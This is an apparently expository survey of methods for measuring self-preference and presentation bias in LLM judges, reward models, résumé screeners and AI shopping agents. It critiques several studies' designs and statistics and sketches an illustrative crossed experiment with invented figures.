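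The test is a paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. With 100 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.20 in the differences, the standard error is 0.02, so an average difference of 0.05 would be 2.5 standard errors above zero. Pairing removes much of the noise because each question serves as its own control.

Roytburg and colleagues re-tested four earlier experiments in this way. The table averages their results for individual judges and tasks.

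| Experiment | Support for own worse answers | Excess over substitutes | Significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, facts and code (Chen, Wei and colleagues) | 40% | +4.4 points | 16 of 33 |
| Instructions, translation and truthfulness (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | 36% | +7.2 points | 11 of 14 |
| Reading comprehension (Mahbub and Feng) | 33% | −2.5 points | 1 of 3 |
| News summaries (the 2024 experiments) | 48% | −20.7 points | 0 of 4 |

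Descriptions of the paper's headline number, 89.6%, conflict. The abstract uses it for the results that remain significant, while the introduction uses it for the share of self-preference that comes from the judges' uncertainty. The conference's lay summary gives it as the share of reported cases with no self-preference.

The detailed results support the interpretation in the introduction. For each judge and task, the researchers calculated how far the measured self-preference fell when they subtracted the support for substitutes. On factual questions, for example, Qwen2.5 7B supported its own worse answers 52.8% of the time. Subtracting the support for substitutes left 10.3 points, a fall of 80.5%. The average fall was 89.6% across the 50 results that don't involve news summaries.

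Averaging the percentage falls is awkward because a fall can exceed 100%. Llama 3.2 3B went from 18.7% to an excess of −12.6 points, a fall of 167%, which offsets smaller falls elsewhere. Averaging the points directly gives 38.8% support and an excess of 4.8 points, so about 12% remains instead of 10.4%. Under either method, most of what earlier experiments counted as harmful self-preference also appears when the judge has no answer of its own in the comparison.

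The remainder is mostly in larger models. Qwen2.5 72B had an excess of 20 points in mathematics, 19 on factual questions and 10 in code, though the mathematics figure is based on only 20 wrong answers. Qwen2.5 3B had an excess of at most 3 points in each area. This partly supports Chen, Wei and colleagues' finding that stronger models favor their own mistakes more, but the effect is much smaller.

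### How good are the substitutes?

Two answers that both lose to a reference answer can still differ in quality, which may have affected the results for news summaries. The summaries substituted for GPT-4's came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all much newer models, and their losing summaries may well have been better than GPT-4's. The excess of about −20 points is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 disfavors its own writing, and the re-test doesn't rule out that GPT-4 favors it.

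For the other tasks, the matching looks better. Across judges and tasks, a judge's win rate correlated at 0.85 with the average win rate of its substitutes. The researchers also repeated the mathematics, facts and code tests using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Three large models kept a clear excess: 13 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 12 for Qwen2.5 32B and 8 for Qwen2.5 72B. The excess for the other eight was zero or below.

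The stricter version, in which both texts reach the same wrong answer, is more relevant to presentation effects. In the ordinary version, the judge may favor its own text because it still believes the answer. When the answers are the same, that belief gives it no reason to prefer either text, and only the explanations and their wording can differ. The explanations may still contain different errors, so this is not a pure test of style.

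Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned at length before deciding. In the re-test, which included the control, reasoning reduced Llama 3.3 70B's excess on factual questions from 23 to 10 points but raised Qwen2.5 7B's excess in mathematics from 9 to 19. Reasoning may help a judge find the right answer without reducing its self-preference when it gets the answer wrong.

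### Human scores as the standard

Many tasks have no answer key. Spiliopoulou and colleagues instead had nine models answer 596 prompts and collected three trained people's ratings of every answer on qualities such as completeness and accuracy. The same nine models then scored all the answers. The researchers fitted this regression, which also has terms for each judge's general severity and for the quality rated:

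judge's score = β · (human score) + γ · (own answer) + λ · (same family) + other terms

The authorship brackets equal 1 if true and 0 if false. β measures how closely the judge's scores follow human scores, γ is the bonus the judge gives its own answers, and λ is the bonus it gives answers by related models, such as when one Claude model judges another. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, an answer with a human score of 0.5 gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

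GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a significant bonus, two older Claude models gave almost none, and Llama 3 8B penalized its own answers. The GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. The bonuses were only around 0.02, but most scores lay between 0.90 and 1, and the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also about 0.02.

The estimates depend on the human scores measuring quality well. If a judge's answers are better and noisy ratings show only part of the difference, the regression assigns the rest to γ. The method also assumes that people and judges score style the same way. A judge that rates bulleted lists higher than people do, and writes a lot of them, would seem to favor its own answers. Controlling for length hardly changed the results, but length is only one feature of style.

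*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, reduces this problem with a second subtraction. It measures how much more a judge favors a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the corresponding figure for six control judges. This cancels out any preference that all the judges share but people lack. Most of the differences were still positive.

### Answers of equal quality

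Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove quality differences by selecting pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer on a ten-point scale in quarter-point steps. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than a quarter point.

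Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equal ones by other models. The researchers counted how often it picked its own answer in both orders. As a baseline, they took equal pairs by two other models, designated one answer as the target, and counted how often the judge picked the target in both orders. The bias is the first share minus the second:

| Judge | Picks own answer | Picks target | Difference |
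|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly disfavored them, and three showed no clear difference. A model's ability to judge didn't predict whether it favored or disfavored its own answers, since LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally accurate on pairs with a large gap in quality (87% and 84%).

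Contrary to what Yang and colleagues believe, subtracting the baseline can't remove preferences for length and style, because the choice of target has nothing to do with style. A judge that always picks the longer answer, and whose own answers are always the longest, would pick the target half the time, since the target is the longer answer in half of the pairs, but would pick its own answer every time. Its measured bias would be +50 points, although who wrote the answers had no effect on its choices. The baseline does correct for inconsistency, because a judge that often changes its choice when the order of the answers changes will rarely pick any answer twice.

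So the table may partly show which models like their own writing style more than GPT-5 and Gemini like it. The equal scores are also approximate. On deliberately difficult cases, three experts and the automatic method agreed 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equally good.

### Comparing judges instead of answers

A researcher who shows the same answers to different judges doesn't need to match answers. Awuni and colleagues did this in their experiment on family preference, which had 9,312 judgments by Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models. No model judged its own answers.

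They give a good demonstration of how the more obvious comparison fails. Each judge has one vote to divide in every pair, so an even split would give each family 0.5. The figures below are average support:

| Family | From its own judge | That judge's support for the others | Apparent bias | Other judges' support for this family | Corrected bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | +0.160 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
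| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 7.6 points more support than the other judges gave the same answers. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families makes Qwen seem strongly biased and Yi perfectly fair, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Across the four families, this apparent bias had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality. The corrected bias, measured against the other judges, ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

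The comparison doesn't require known correct answers, since every judge sees the same texts. It could still mislead if a judge were better than the others at recognizing real strengths in answers from its own model family. As a check, Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to the regression for the pairs on which two people agreed. The family coefficient rose only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. But the two people agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they labeled, so their verdicts are a rough measure of quality.

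The estimate may also be too low. When a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers, the researchers recorded a tie, which removes any family preference along with the position bias. On the pairs where the order made no difference, the family preference was 21 points. These pairs are a selected group, and some judges gave far more of the verdicts than others, so 21 points isn't a corrected estimate.

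### A program that checks the fix

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four mid-sized models write short texts under rules such as "respond in all capital letters", and used a program to check whether the texts followed them. When the program found a broken rule, the researchers generated a small edit that fixed it without breaking another. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A second model, which had not written the draft, also decided whether to accept the edit, but in a new conversation.

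A model that favors its own writing should reject more valid corrections to it than other models do. Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of valid corrections, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to 2.7), so there was no sign of self-preference.

The design could hide a self-preference, although the interval seems to rule out even a modest one. The second model always came from a different family, and some families are stricter editors than others. The models that wrote the drafts all had rejection rates between 14% and 18%, while the second models' rates ranged from 9% to 44%. Llama's drafts happened to get very strict second readers, which made Llama look 28 points more open to correction than those readers. The researchers suggest having every other family judge each draft.

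Their program also checks only whether an edit follows the rules, so it can miss other flaws. One author rejected an edit that added a required name to a limerick because it broke the rhyme scheme. The program counted the edit as good, but the author's objection was reasonable. Authors cited a flaw in the edit for 38 of their 39 rejections. These stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused the decisions, though some of the rejections were probably correct.

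### Why the results differ

These experiments hold different things constant:

| Study | Standard of quality | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | Answer keys, program tests or model judges | Judge, question and reference answer | The worse answer |
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Human scores | Judge and human score | The answer |
| Yang and colleagues | Two model judges | Judge | The pair of answers |
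| Awuni and colleagues | None in the main comparison | Both answers | The judge |
| Guey and Bougault | A program | Draft and edit | The judge and its conversation |

A new answer may be better or worse than the original, as may have happened with the news summaries, and a new judge may be stricter, as happened with the limericks and other drafts. Awuni and colleagues avoid the problem of stricter judges because each judge has to divide one vote between two answers and so cannot be strict with both.

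The task also matters. Judging whether a text is in capital letters leaves little room for taste, while instructions, translation and truthfulness leave more. In Roytburg and colleagues' re-tests, the excess was larger for those three than for mathematics, facts and code. Product descriptions don't quite fit this pattern. Advertising leaves plenty of room for taste, yet Żatuchin found no detectable preference among models for their own descriptions, perhaps because the descriptions were all based on the same facts.

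The judges also differ in age and strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored its own answers when measured by one method, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly disfavored its own when measured by another. The difference could come from the models, the methods or both. A figure for "LLM self-preference" from any of these experiments can't be assumed to hold for a new judge.

### The limits of oracle labels

When language models supply the reference verdicts, they may share the preferences of the judge being tested. Chen, Wang and colleagues relied on three model judges for their open-ended tasks, and Roytburg and colleagues reused those verdicts. The three judges agreed with one another fairly well (kappa of 0.60 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but a shared preference for polished prose could also produce that agreement.

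In the product experiment, all five models chose GPT-4's descriptions over human-written ones at least 77% of the time, although both described the same product. If a researcher had used the other four models as the oracle for GPT-4, nearly all of GPT-4's votes for its own descriptions would have counted as recognizing merit. The measured bias would have been close to zero, even though the product gave no reason for the preference.

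Subtracting the support for a substitute has a related limit. If a judge favors confident, well-organized wrong answers from any model, the substitutes benefit as much as the judge's own answers do. The excess is then zero, which is the right result for self-preference, even though presentation still affected the judge's choices.

Answer keys don't depend on anyone's taste, but few real choices, such as which kettle to buy or which applicant to hire, have one. Even where keys exist, researchers usually discard the pairs in which both answers are correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues do so because a judge might choose between two correct answers by style. Discarding these pairs makes accuracy easier to define, but it also removes the cases in which style can most affect the choice.

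A correct verdict can also rest on style. Suppose the correct answer is the longer one in 80% of the pairs in a test. A judge that only compares lengths will be right 80% of the time, and so will one that checks every line of working but makes a mistake in one pair out of five. Their accuracy would differ on pairs where the wrong answer is longer, but an ordinary collection may have few of those.

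## Varying quality and presentation together

Researchers can write a plain and a polished description for both a better and a worse item, then include pairs that ordinary collections lack, in which only the worse item has the polished description. This design *crosses* quality with presentation, so it can show how large a difference between the items must be to outweigh presentation. A model that prefers the polished listing of two identical products might switch to the plainer one to save a dollar, or it might choose the polished one even at twice the price.

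### The price of a sentence

Buecheler and colleagues measured the trade-off in money. They added a sentence to one of two matched products and raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's. At every step they balanced the order of the products and which of the two had the sentence. The *price-equivalent* of the sentence is the premium at which the model's choices split evenly. These are GPT-4o's results for headphones:

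| Added sentence | Chosen at equal prices | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| A neutral fact | about 100% | 2.0% |
| Best seller, with over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (the rival's listing says 1 out of 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

At equal prices, the scarcity claim looks much stronger than the wording about returns. But a price premium of 1.6% cancels the scarcity claim's effect, while it takes a premium of 22.3% to cancel the effect of the wording about returns. Only the last row shows a pure presentation effect, because the sentences in the other rows add information.

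Buecheler and colleagues also tested twelve truthful versions of one full listing, all written by a language model from the same facts and sales claims. The price-equivalent ranged from 2.3% to 8.0% across versions. That range comes from a single pair of products, but it suggests that ordinary rewording can be worth several percent of the price.

A price-equivalent also depends on how strongly the model responds to price. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the product with the "9 out of 10" wording even when it cost more than twice as much as the alternative. But Nova Micro also picked the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when one cost 10% more, so its large price-equivalent mostly reflects a weak response to price. Llama 3.3 70B almost never picked the more expensive product, and it showed no preference between the two wordings.

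### Validity and invariance

*Validity* is the share of pairs in which a decider chooses the better item. *Invariance* is the share of pairs in which it keeps its choice when only the presentation changes, or 100% minus the flip rate.

A program that always chose the product whose code came first in the alphabet would be perfectly invariant to rewording, but it would pick the better product only about half the time. A judge can also have the same validity with plain and polished descriptions without being invariant. If it picks the better product in 80% of pairs with each kind of description, but errs on different pairs each time, its choice changes in 40% of pairs.

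There is a limit to this. If every pair contains a better item, a choice can change only when at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. With error rates e₀ and e₁ under the two presentations, the flip rate therefore lies in this range:

|e₁ − e₀| ≤ flip rate ≤ e₀ + e₁

The flip rate must approach zero as both error rates do. This doesn't apply to equally good items, because neither choice is wrong. A decider could always choose the better item when there is one and still break every tie by the quality of the prose. Testing only unequal pairs would miss that preference.

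### Résumés with one more qualification

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built résumé pairs with a known better candidate. They used language models to turn 186 real job advertisements into lists of required and preferred qualifications, and to write a base résumé for each job that met exactly the required ones. They then made weaker candidates by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding up to three preferred qualifications. The stronger candidate in each pair had every qualification the weaker one had and more, so the researchers didn't have to weigh different qualifications against each other, such as a degree against a year of experience.

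Nine models compared the résumés and were told to abstain if two candidates were equally qualified. The first three columns of figures below show how often some of these models chose the stronger candidate, averaged over résumés written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The last column shows how often they abstained on equal pairs for software engineering jobs.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Abstained on equal pairs |
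|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 95% | 98% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 72% | 82% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 76% | 77% | 18% |

Gemma 3 usually found the stronger candidate but also picked a winner in most of the equal pairs, while Llama 3.3 abstained on nearly all the equal pairs and on many unequal ones. In software engineering, Llama chose the stronger candidate in 72% of unequal pairs and abstained in 26%, so it was right about 97% of the time when it did choose. Its validity is low mainly because it often abstains, which might suit an employer who has people to review the undecided cases.

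The instructions also affect how readily a model chooses. When the researchers reworded the prompt by hand, Gemma's abstentions on equal pairs rose from 37% to 89%, but its validity on software jobs fell from 96% to 69%. Each pair of figures therefore applies to only one prompt, and ranking models on either figure alone would be misleading.

Each equal pair contains two rewordings of the same base résumé, but the researchers also gave each copy a different demographic signal, so the pairs are not a clean test of invariance. In half of the pairs, the signal was a name associated with a race and gender, and in the other half it was an award or a position in an organization, such as chair of a group for Black women in computer science. When a model failed to abstain, the cause could have been the rewording, the signal, or a reluctance to abstain.

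The awards and positions may also be relevant to the job. A "Rising Star" award for software engineers is some evidence of skill, and an employer might value it differently from chairing a society. Most models abstained less often on these pairs than on pairs with names only. The researchers would need to compare the two rewordings under matched names with no awards to isolate the effect of wording, and identical texts under different names to isolate the effect of the signal.

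The unequal pairs offer weak evidence of a presentation effect. In 28 of them, the extra qualification appeared only in the summary at the top of the résumé. Models chose the stronger candidate in 66% of these cases, compared with 83% when the qualification appeared in the body. Nearly all of the 28 involved soft skills such as curiosity, but validity was 81% for soft skills overall, so placement may also have mattered.

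Some of the known answers are also open to dispute. In one pair, seven of eight models abstained from choosing between a candidate with a computer science degree and one who listed no education, and Castleman and colleagues counted these abstentions as errors. But the job advertisement asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", which the second candidate may well have had.

### Five versions of each résumé

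Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, varied presentation much more deliberately. They used O*NET, an American database of occupations, to create 102 fictional candidates for 17 jobs. Each job had two qualified candidates, two borderline ones and two underqualified ones. Every candidate's résumé came in five versions:

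- an original with bullet points
- a wordier version
- one with the bullet points turned into paragraphs
- one in the polished prose typical of AI
- one with the jumbled layout that often results when software extracts text from a document.

Before any model received the résumés, a program rejected versions that lacked a required fact, added a skill or revealed the candidate's level. It passed 505 of the 510 versions. The published numbers of pairs are consistent with all five rejected versions belonging to one candidate, so the program seems not to have rejected any individual rewrite for changing the facts. These checks could easily miss a claim that had become more confident, a common fault when models paraphrase.

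Each model scored one résumé at a time, so the order of the candidates could not affect the result. The researchers then compared the scores within each job. The baseline was BM25, a search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query.

| Scorer | Validity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
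| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| BM25 | 48.8% | 4.0% |

BM25 behaves much like the imaginary program that sorts by product code. Its choices hardly ever changed, because the five versions kept most of the phrases it was matching. But it was no better than chance at finding the stronger candidate. Llama 3.1 had the best validity, yet the results of nearly a third of its comparisons changed with the presentation.

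The researchers recorded each comparison as a win for one candidate, a win for the other or a tie, and counted any change among these three outcomes as a flip. A move from a 7–7 tie to 7–8 therefore counts the same as a reversal from 8–7 to 7–8.

The flip rate also includes pairs of candidates at the same level. Six candidates make 15 pairs, and three of them, a fifth of the total, are at the same level. Good scores for these pairs should be tied or nearly tied, so a small change in either score can cause a flip. Even if all of the same-level comparisons had flipped, Llama 3.1's choice would still have changed in at least 12% of the comparisons between different levels. If none had flipped, the figure would be 37%. For Gemma 2, the same calculation gives at least 32%.

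Ties also affect validity, because Chen and Xiao count a tie between unequal candidates as a failure. With a plain prompt, Gemma 2 had a validity of 28.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably gave many candidates equal scores. With the prompt format it was trained on, its validity doubled, but its flip rate rose from 36.3% to 45.6%. A model that gave every candidate the same score would have a flip rate of zero and a validity of zero, so a model that starts to distinguish between candidates can improve its validity while its flip rate gets worse.

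Chen and Xiao don't report how often a second run on the original résumés changed a choice, so some of the flips may be ordinary randomness. The models they tested are also small, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, and date from 2024 or earlier. The results show that the problem exists, but the 29.6% figure is a poor estimate for current frontier models.

The effect on Qwen2.5 varied with the kind of rewriting. Jumbling the layout changed 47.2% of its choices, using AI-style prose changed 40.4%, converting the text to paragraphs changed 38.0%, and adding extra words changed 25.2%. A jumbled résumé may be hard to read, so the changes it caused don't necessarily show a preference for neat documents.

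Chen and Xiao changed the presentation of both candidates in a pair, so the flip rate measures how often the ranking changes when both résumés switch to the same new style. It doesn't measure how often a weak candidate with a polished résumé beats a strong one with a plain résumé. That rate could be calculated from the existing data without running any model again, because every version of every résumé already has its own score.

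### Right and wrong answers in three styles

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on answers that differ in both correctness and presentation. It contains 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, mathematics and programming, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Each answer has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives a grid of nine comparisons per prompt.

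In the three *normal* comparisons, both answers have the same style. The correct answer is more elaborate in the three *easy* comparisons, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the three *hard* ones. The benchmark reports accuracy for each group.

For example, one reward model scored three short answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. The extra words are about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, so they add a little content as well as length, but they changed the score far more than the error did.

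More recent scores come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026) and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). The table puts some of them beside two results from 2024:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | +42.4 points |
| SOLAR 10.7B (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | −11.9 points |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | +35.5 points |
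| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | +21.8 points |
| BR-RM, Qwen 8B | 91.7% | 87.3% | 76.1% | +15.6 points |

The 2024 Skywork model had the highest average in the original test. Its accuracy was 28 points lower on the hard comparisons than on the normal ones, so an elaborate style turned more than a third of its correct verdicts into wrong ones. In mathematics, its accuracy on the hard comparisons was 28.4%.

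A model can score well on the hard comparisons and still be influenced by style. SOLAR did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, which suggests that it preferred plainer answers. The difference between easy and hard accuracy better measures style's influence, and normal accuracy better measures whether the model can recognize the correct answer.

Reading the three figures together also shows what a remedy has changed. *Patterning in Practice* describes a method for reducing bias in a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6% and easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.0%, while normal accuracy barely changed, from 70.6% to 71.2%. The method reduced the influence of style without making the model much better at telling right responses from wrong ones. The average rose by less than two points, so it shows little of this change on its own.

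The best scores are now much higher. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 92.8% for the Llama 3.1 8B version of Skywork V2. Since the average weights the three groups equally, hard accuracy must be at least 78.4%, even if accuracy on the other two is perfect. In 2024, no model in the top 20 reached 70%.

The three styles differ in content as well as presentation. Liu and colleagues made the concise answers by having GPT-4o summarize the detailed ones. For general knowledge questions, this cut correct answers from an average of 351 tokens to 40, which must have removed a great deal of content. GPT-4o also seems to have cut content when removing the formatting, despite instructions not to. Correct answers to the safety prompts averaged 385 tokens with Markdown and 172 without, and formatting marks can't account for a difference that large. A reward model that prefers a full answer with one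 mistake to a brief correct one may be rewarding the additional information. That preference is still wrong on a test of correctness, but attributing all of it to style would be a mistake.

### Position, badges and price in a mock shop

In their mock shop, Allouah and colleagues varied presentation and substance independently on 500 random pages for each of eight product categories. They then used the logit model to convert each effect into a price. If β is the coefficient for a change and β_price the coefficient for the logarithm of the price, a seller who gets the change can multiply the price by this factor and remain as attractive as before:

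price factor = exp(−β/β_price)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficients were 1.224 for the top row and −1.623 for price. The ratio of their magnitudes is 0.754, and exp(0.754) is about 2.13, so being in the top row offset a price increase of about 113%. A negative figure in the table is the price cut needed to offset the change.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
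|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| "Sponsored" tag | −8% | −14% | −11% |

Only the first row of the table shows a pure presentation effect. A buyer could learn something about the product from a platform badge, although badges were assigned at random in this experiment. Placement in the top row was worth about a quarter of a star in rating to Claude Sonnet 4 and an eighth of a star to GPT-4.1.

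The 113% figure should be treated with some caution because about 95% of the price changes in the experiment were between a 45% cut and an 80% increase, and a price that more than doubles is outside that range. Since Allouah and colleagues varied position and price independently, they could have checked whether position mattered less when the price difference was large, but the published model has no term for this.

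Another test in the same paper suggests that these exchange rates depend heavily on what else is on the page. All eight products were identical, except that one cost 10% less. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the cheaper one every time, although the logit model's price coefficient, ignoring position, implies only about a 14.5% chance of that choice, barely above the 12.5% expected by chance. A small discount has less influence when the products also differ in many other ways. Buecheler and colleagues, who used closely matched products, found that being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price to models that responded strongly to price. The models and layouts also differed, so the similarity of the products may explain only part of the contrast with ACES, the shop used by Allouah and colleagues.

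The buyer's instructions also change how the model trades off position against price. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 to prioritize price and ignore position more than tripled its price coefficient. With that coefficient, the top row would have been worth only about 24% of the price, even if position had kept its full effect.

### Rewriting one seller's listing

Allouah and colleagues also tested what a seller could gain by rewriting a product's title. They first recorded each shopping agent's choices on 200 pages per category, with the same eight products in different orders. They then picked one product at random, had GPT-4.1 rewrite its title to appeal to AI shoppers, and showed the agent the same 200 pages with only that title changed.

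The average gain in market share was 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the change was not statistically significant in 18 of the 24 combinations of shopper and category, and in the other six the gain was between 9 and 24 points.

The same logit model can convert these gains into prices. If a product starts with an even one-eighth share of GPT-4.1's choices and gains 5.6 percentage points, its odds of being chosen rise by a factor of about 1.55. Based on the price coefficient, the seller could then charge about 31% more and keep the original share. This conversion is rough because it applies a coefficient from one experiment to another, but it suggests that the average rewrite raised a product's share as much as a substantial discount would.

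The rewrites could change content as well as wording. GPT-4.1 saw the product's detailed feature list as well as its title, and its instructions allowed it to use anything on that list, so it could add facts that the shopper had not seen before. In the study's example, a leather desk pad's share of GPT-4.1's choices rose by 21.8 points. The new title called the pad "Large", moved the waterproof and non-slip features forward, and dropped several uses, including as a writing pad. Both titles gave the dimensions, so "Large" mostly adds emphasis, but dropping the uses changed the content.

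The same title gained only 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 wrote it using sales figures from GPT-4.1 as the shopper, so the seller may have tailored the title to that shopper, or the shopper may have favored its own model's wording. The difference could also be chance, since it comes from one product. A cleaner test would give the rewriting model only the original title, check that every fact survived, and have each shopper judge titles by several models.

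These results come from the October 2025 version of the paper, which Allouah and colleagues revised that December under a longer title. The shopping agents tested were current at the time but are now old. The method will probably stay useful much longer than the numbers, since a single update to Gemini changed which products it chose most often.

### A full crossed experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many years of guarantee a polished kettle listing can outweigh. The experiment could run as follows:

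1. Choose 60 kettles. For each one, create rivals that are identical except for a guarantee that is 0, 1, 2 or 4 years shorter.
2. Write a plain and a polished listing for every version from the same list of facts. Use the same text for the better and worse kettles apart from the guarantee, and check that no fact has gone missing, appeared or changed in strength.
3. For each gap in the guarantee, pair the listings in four ways: both plain, both polished, only the better kettle polished, and only the worse one polished. This gives 16 cells.
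4. Show every pair in both orders, five times each, for a total of 60 × 16 × 2 × 5 = 9,600 choices.
5. Average over orders and runs to get the share of choices that go to the better kettle in each cell.

The results might look like this invented example:

| Extra years of guarantee | Both plain | Both polished | Only the better kettle polished | Only the worse kettle polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
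| 0 | 50% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 79% | 41% |
| 2 | 73% | 73% | 86% | 54% |
| 4 | 88% | 88% | 92% | 82% |

The row with no extra years is an ordinary identical-item experiment. Neither kettle is better, so the researcher labels one of them "better" at random, and the 70% and the 30% describe the same preference.

The break-even point can be estimated from the last column. The model chooses the better kettle over the polished one 41% of the time when its guarantee is one year longer, and 54% of the time when it is two years longer. Linear interpolation puts an even split at about 1.7 years, so the polish has the same effect on the choice as that much extra guarantee. This estimate doesn't assume that the effects of polish and guarantee length add on any scale.

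To measure validity, the researcher can average the three rows in which one kettle is better. The decider is right 74% of the time when both descriptions are plain, but only 59% of the time when only the worse kettle has a polished description. Presentation therefore lowers validity by 15 percentage points. Larger gaps between the guarantees would make this drop smaller, so the figure is hard to interpret without a list of the gaps used.

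The flip rate comes from comparing individual choices in the same two columns, with the kettles and their order held fixed. Suppose the choice differs in 27% of these comparisons and in 9% of comparisons between repeat runs of the same plain pair, an excess of 18 points. This is larger than the 15-point loss of validity because some of the changes switch from the worse kettle to the better one.

The bottom row tests additivity. If polish had the same effect on the log-odds at every gap, as in the earlier log-odds example, the better kettle would win only 76% of the time against a polished rival when it had four extra years. It wins 82%, so polish matters less when the difference in quality is large. In a regression, this appears as an interaction:

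log-odds that the better kettle wins = α·G + β·P + δ·G·P + ρ·F

G is the number of extra years. P is 1 if only the better kettle has the polished listing, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if the two listings have the same style. F is 1 if the better kettle comes first and −1 if it comes second. For these figures δ would be negative, but a single δ would describe them badly because polish keeps its full effect up to two extra years and loses much of it by four. The researcher should therefore report the cells as well as the coefficients. If the "both polished" column were lower than the "both plain" one, that would suggest the polished prose made the guarantee harder to notice.

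The 9,600 choices concern only 60 kettles, so the margins of error should come from resampling kettles rather than individual choices. As with paraphrases, several writers should produce the polished listings. A separate run should allow the answer "no preference", ideally under more than one prompt, given how much rewording the prompt changed Gemma's abstention rate.

The gaps between the options have to be wide enough to include the break-even point. If the model still chose the worse kettle when its guarantee was four years shorter, the researcher would know only that polish outweighed four years of guarantee. Buecheler and colleagues had this problem with coffee machines, because GPT-4o still preferred the "9 out of 10" wording at the highest premium they tested, 26%.

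Years of guarantee are useful because they form a scale. For LLM judges, the number of planted errors in an answer could serve the same purpose. For résumés, Castleman and colleagues already have a scale of one to three qualifications, and Chen and Xiao have five versions of each document. An experiment that combined the two, and gave the polished version to only one candidate at a time, would show how many missing qualifications a well-written résumé can make up for.
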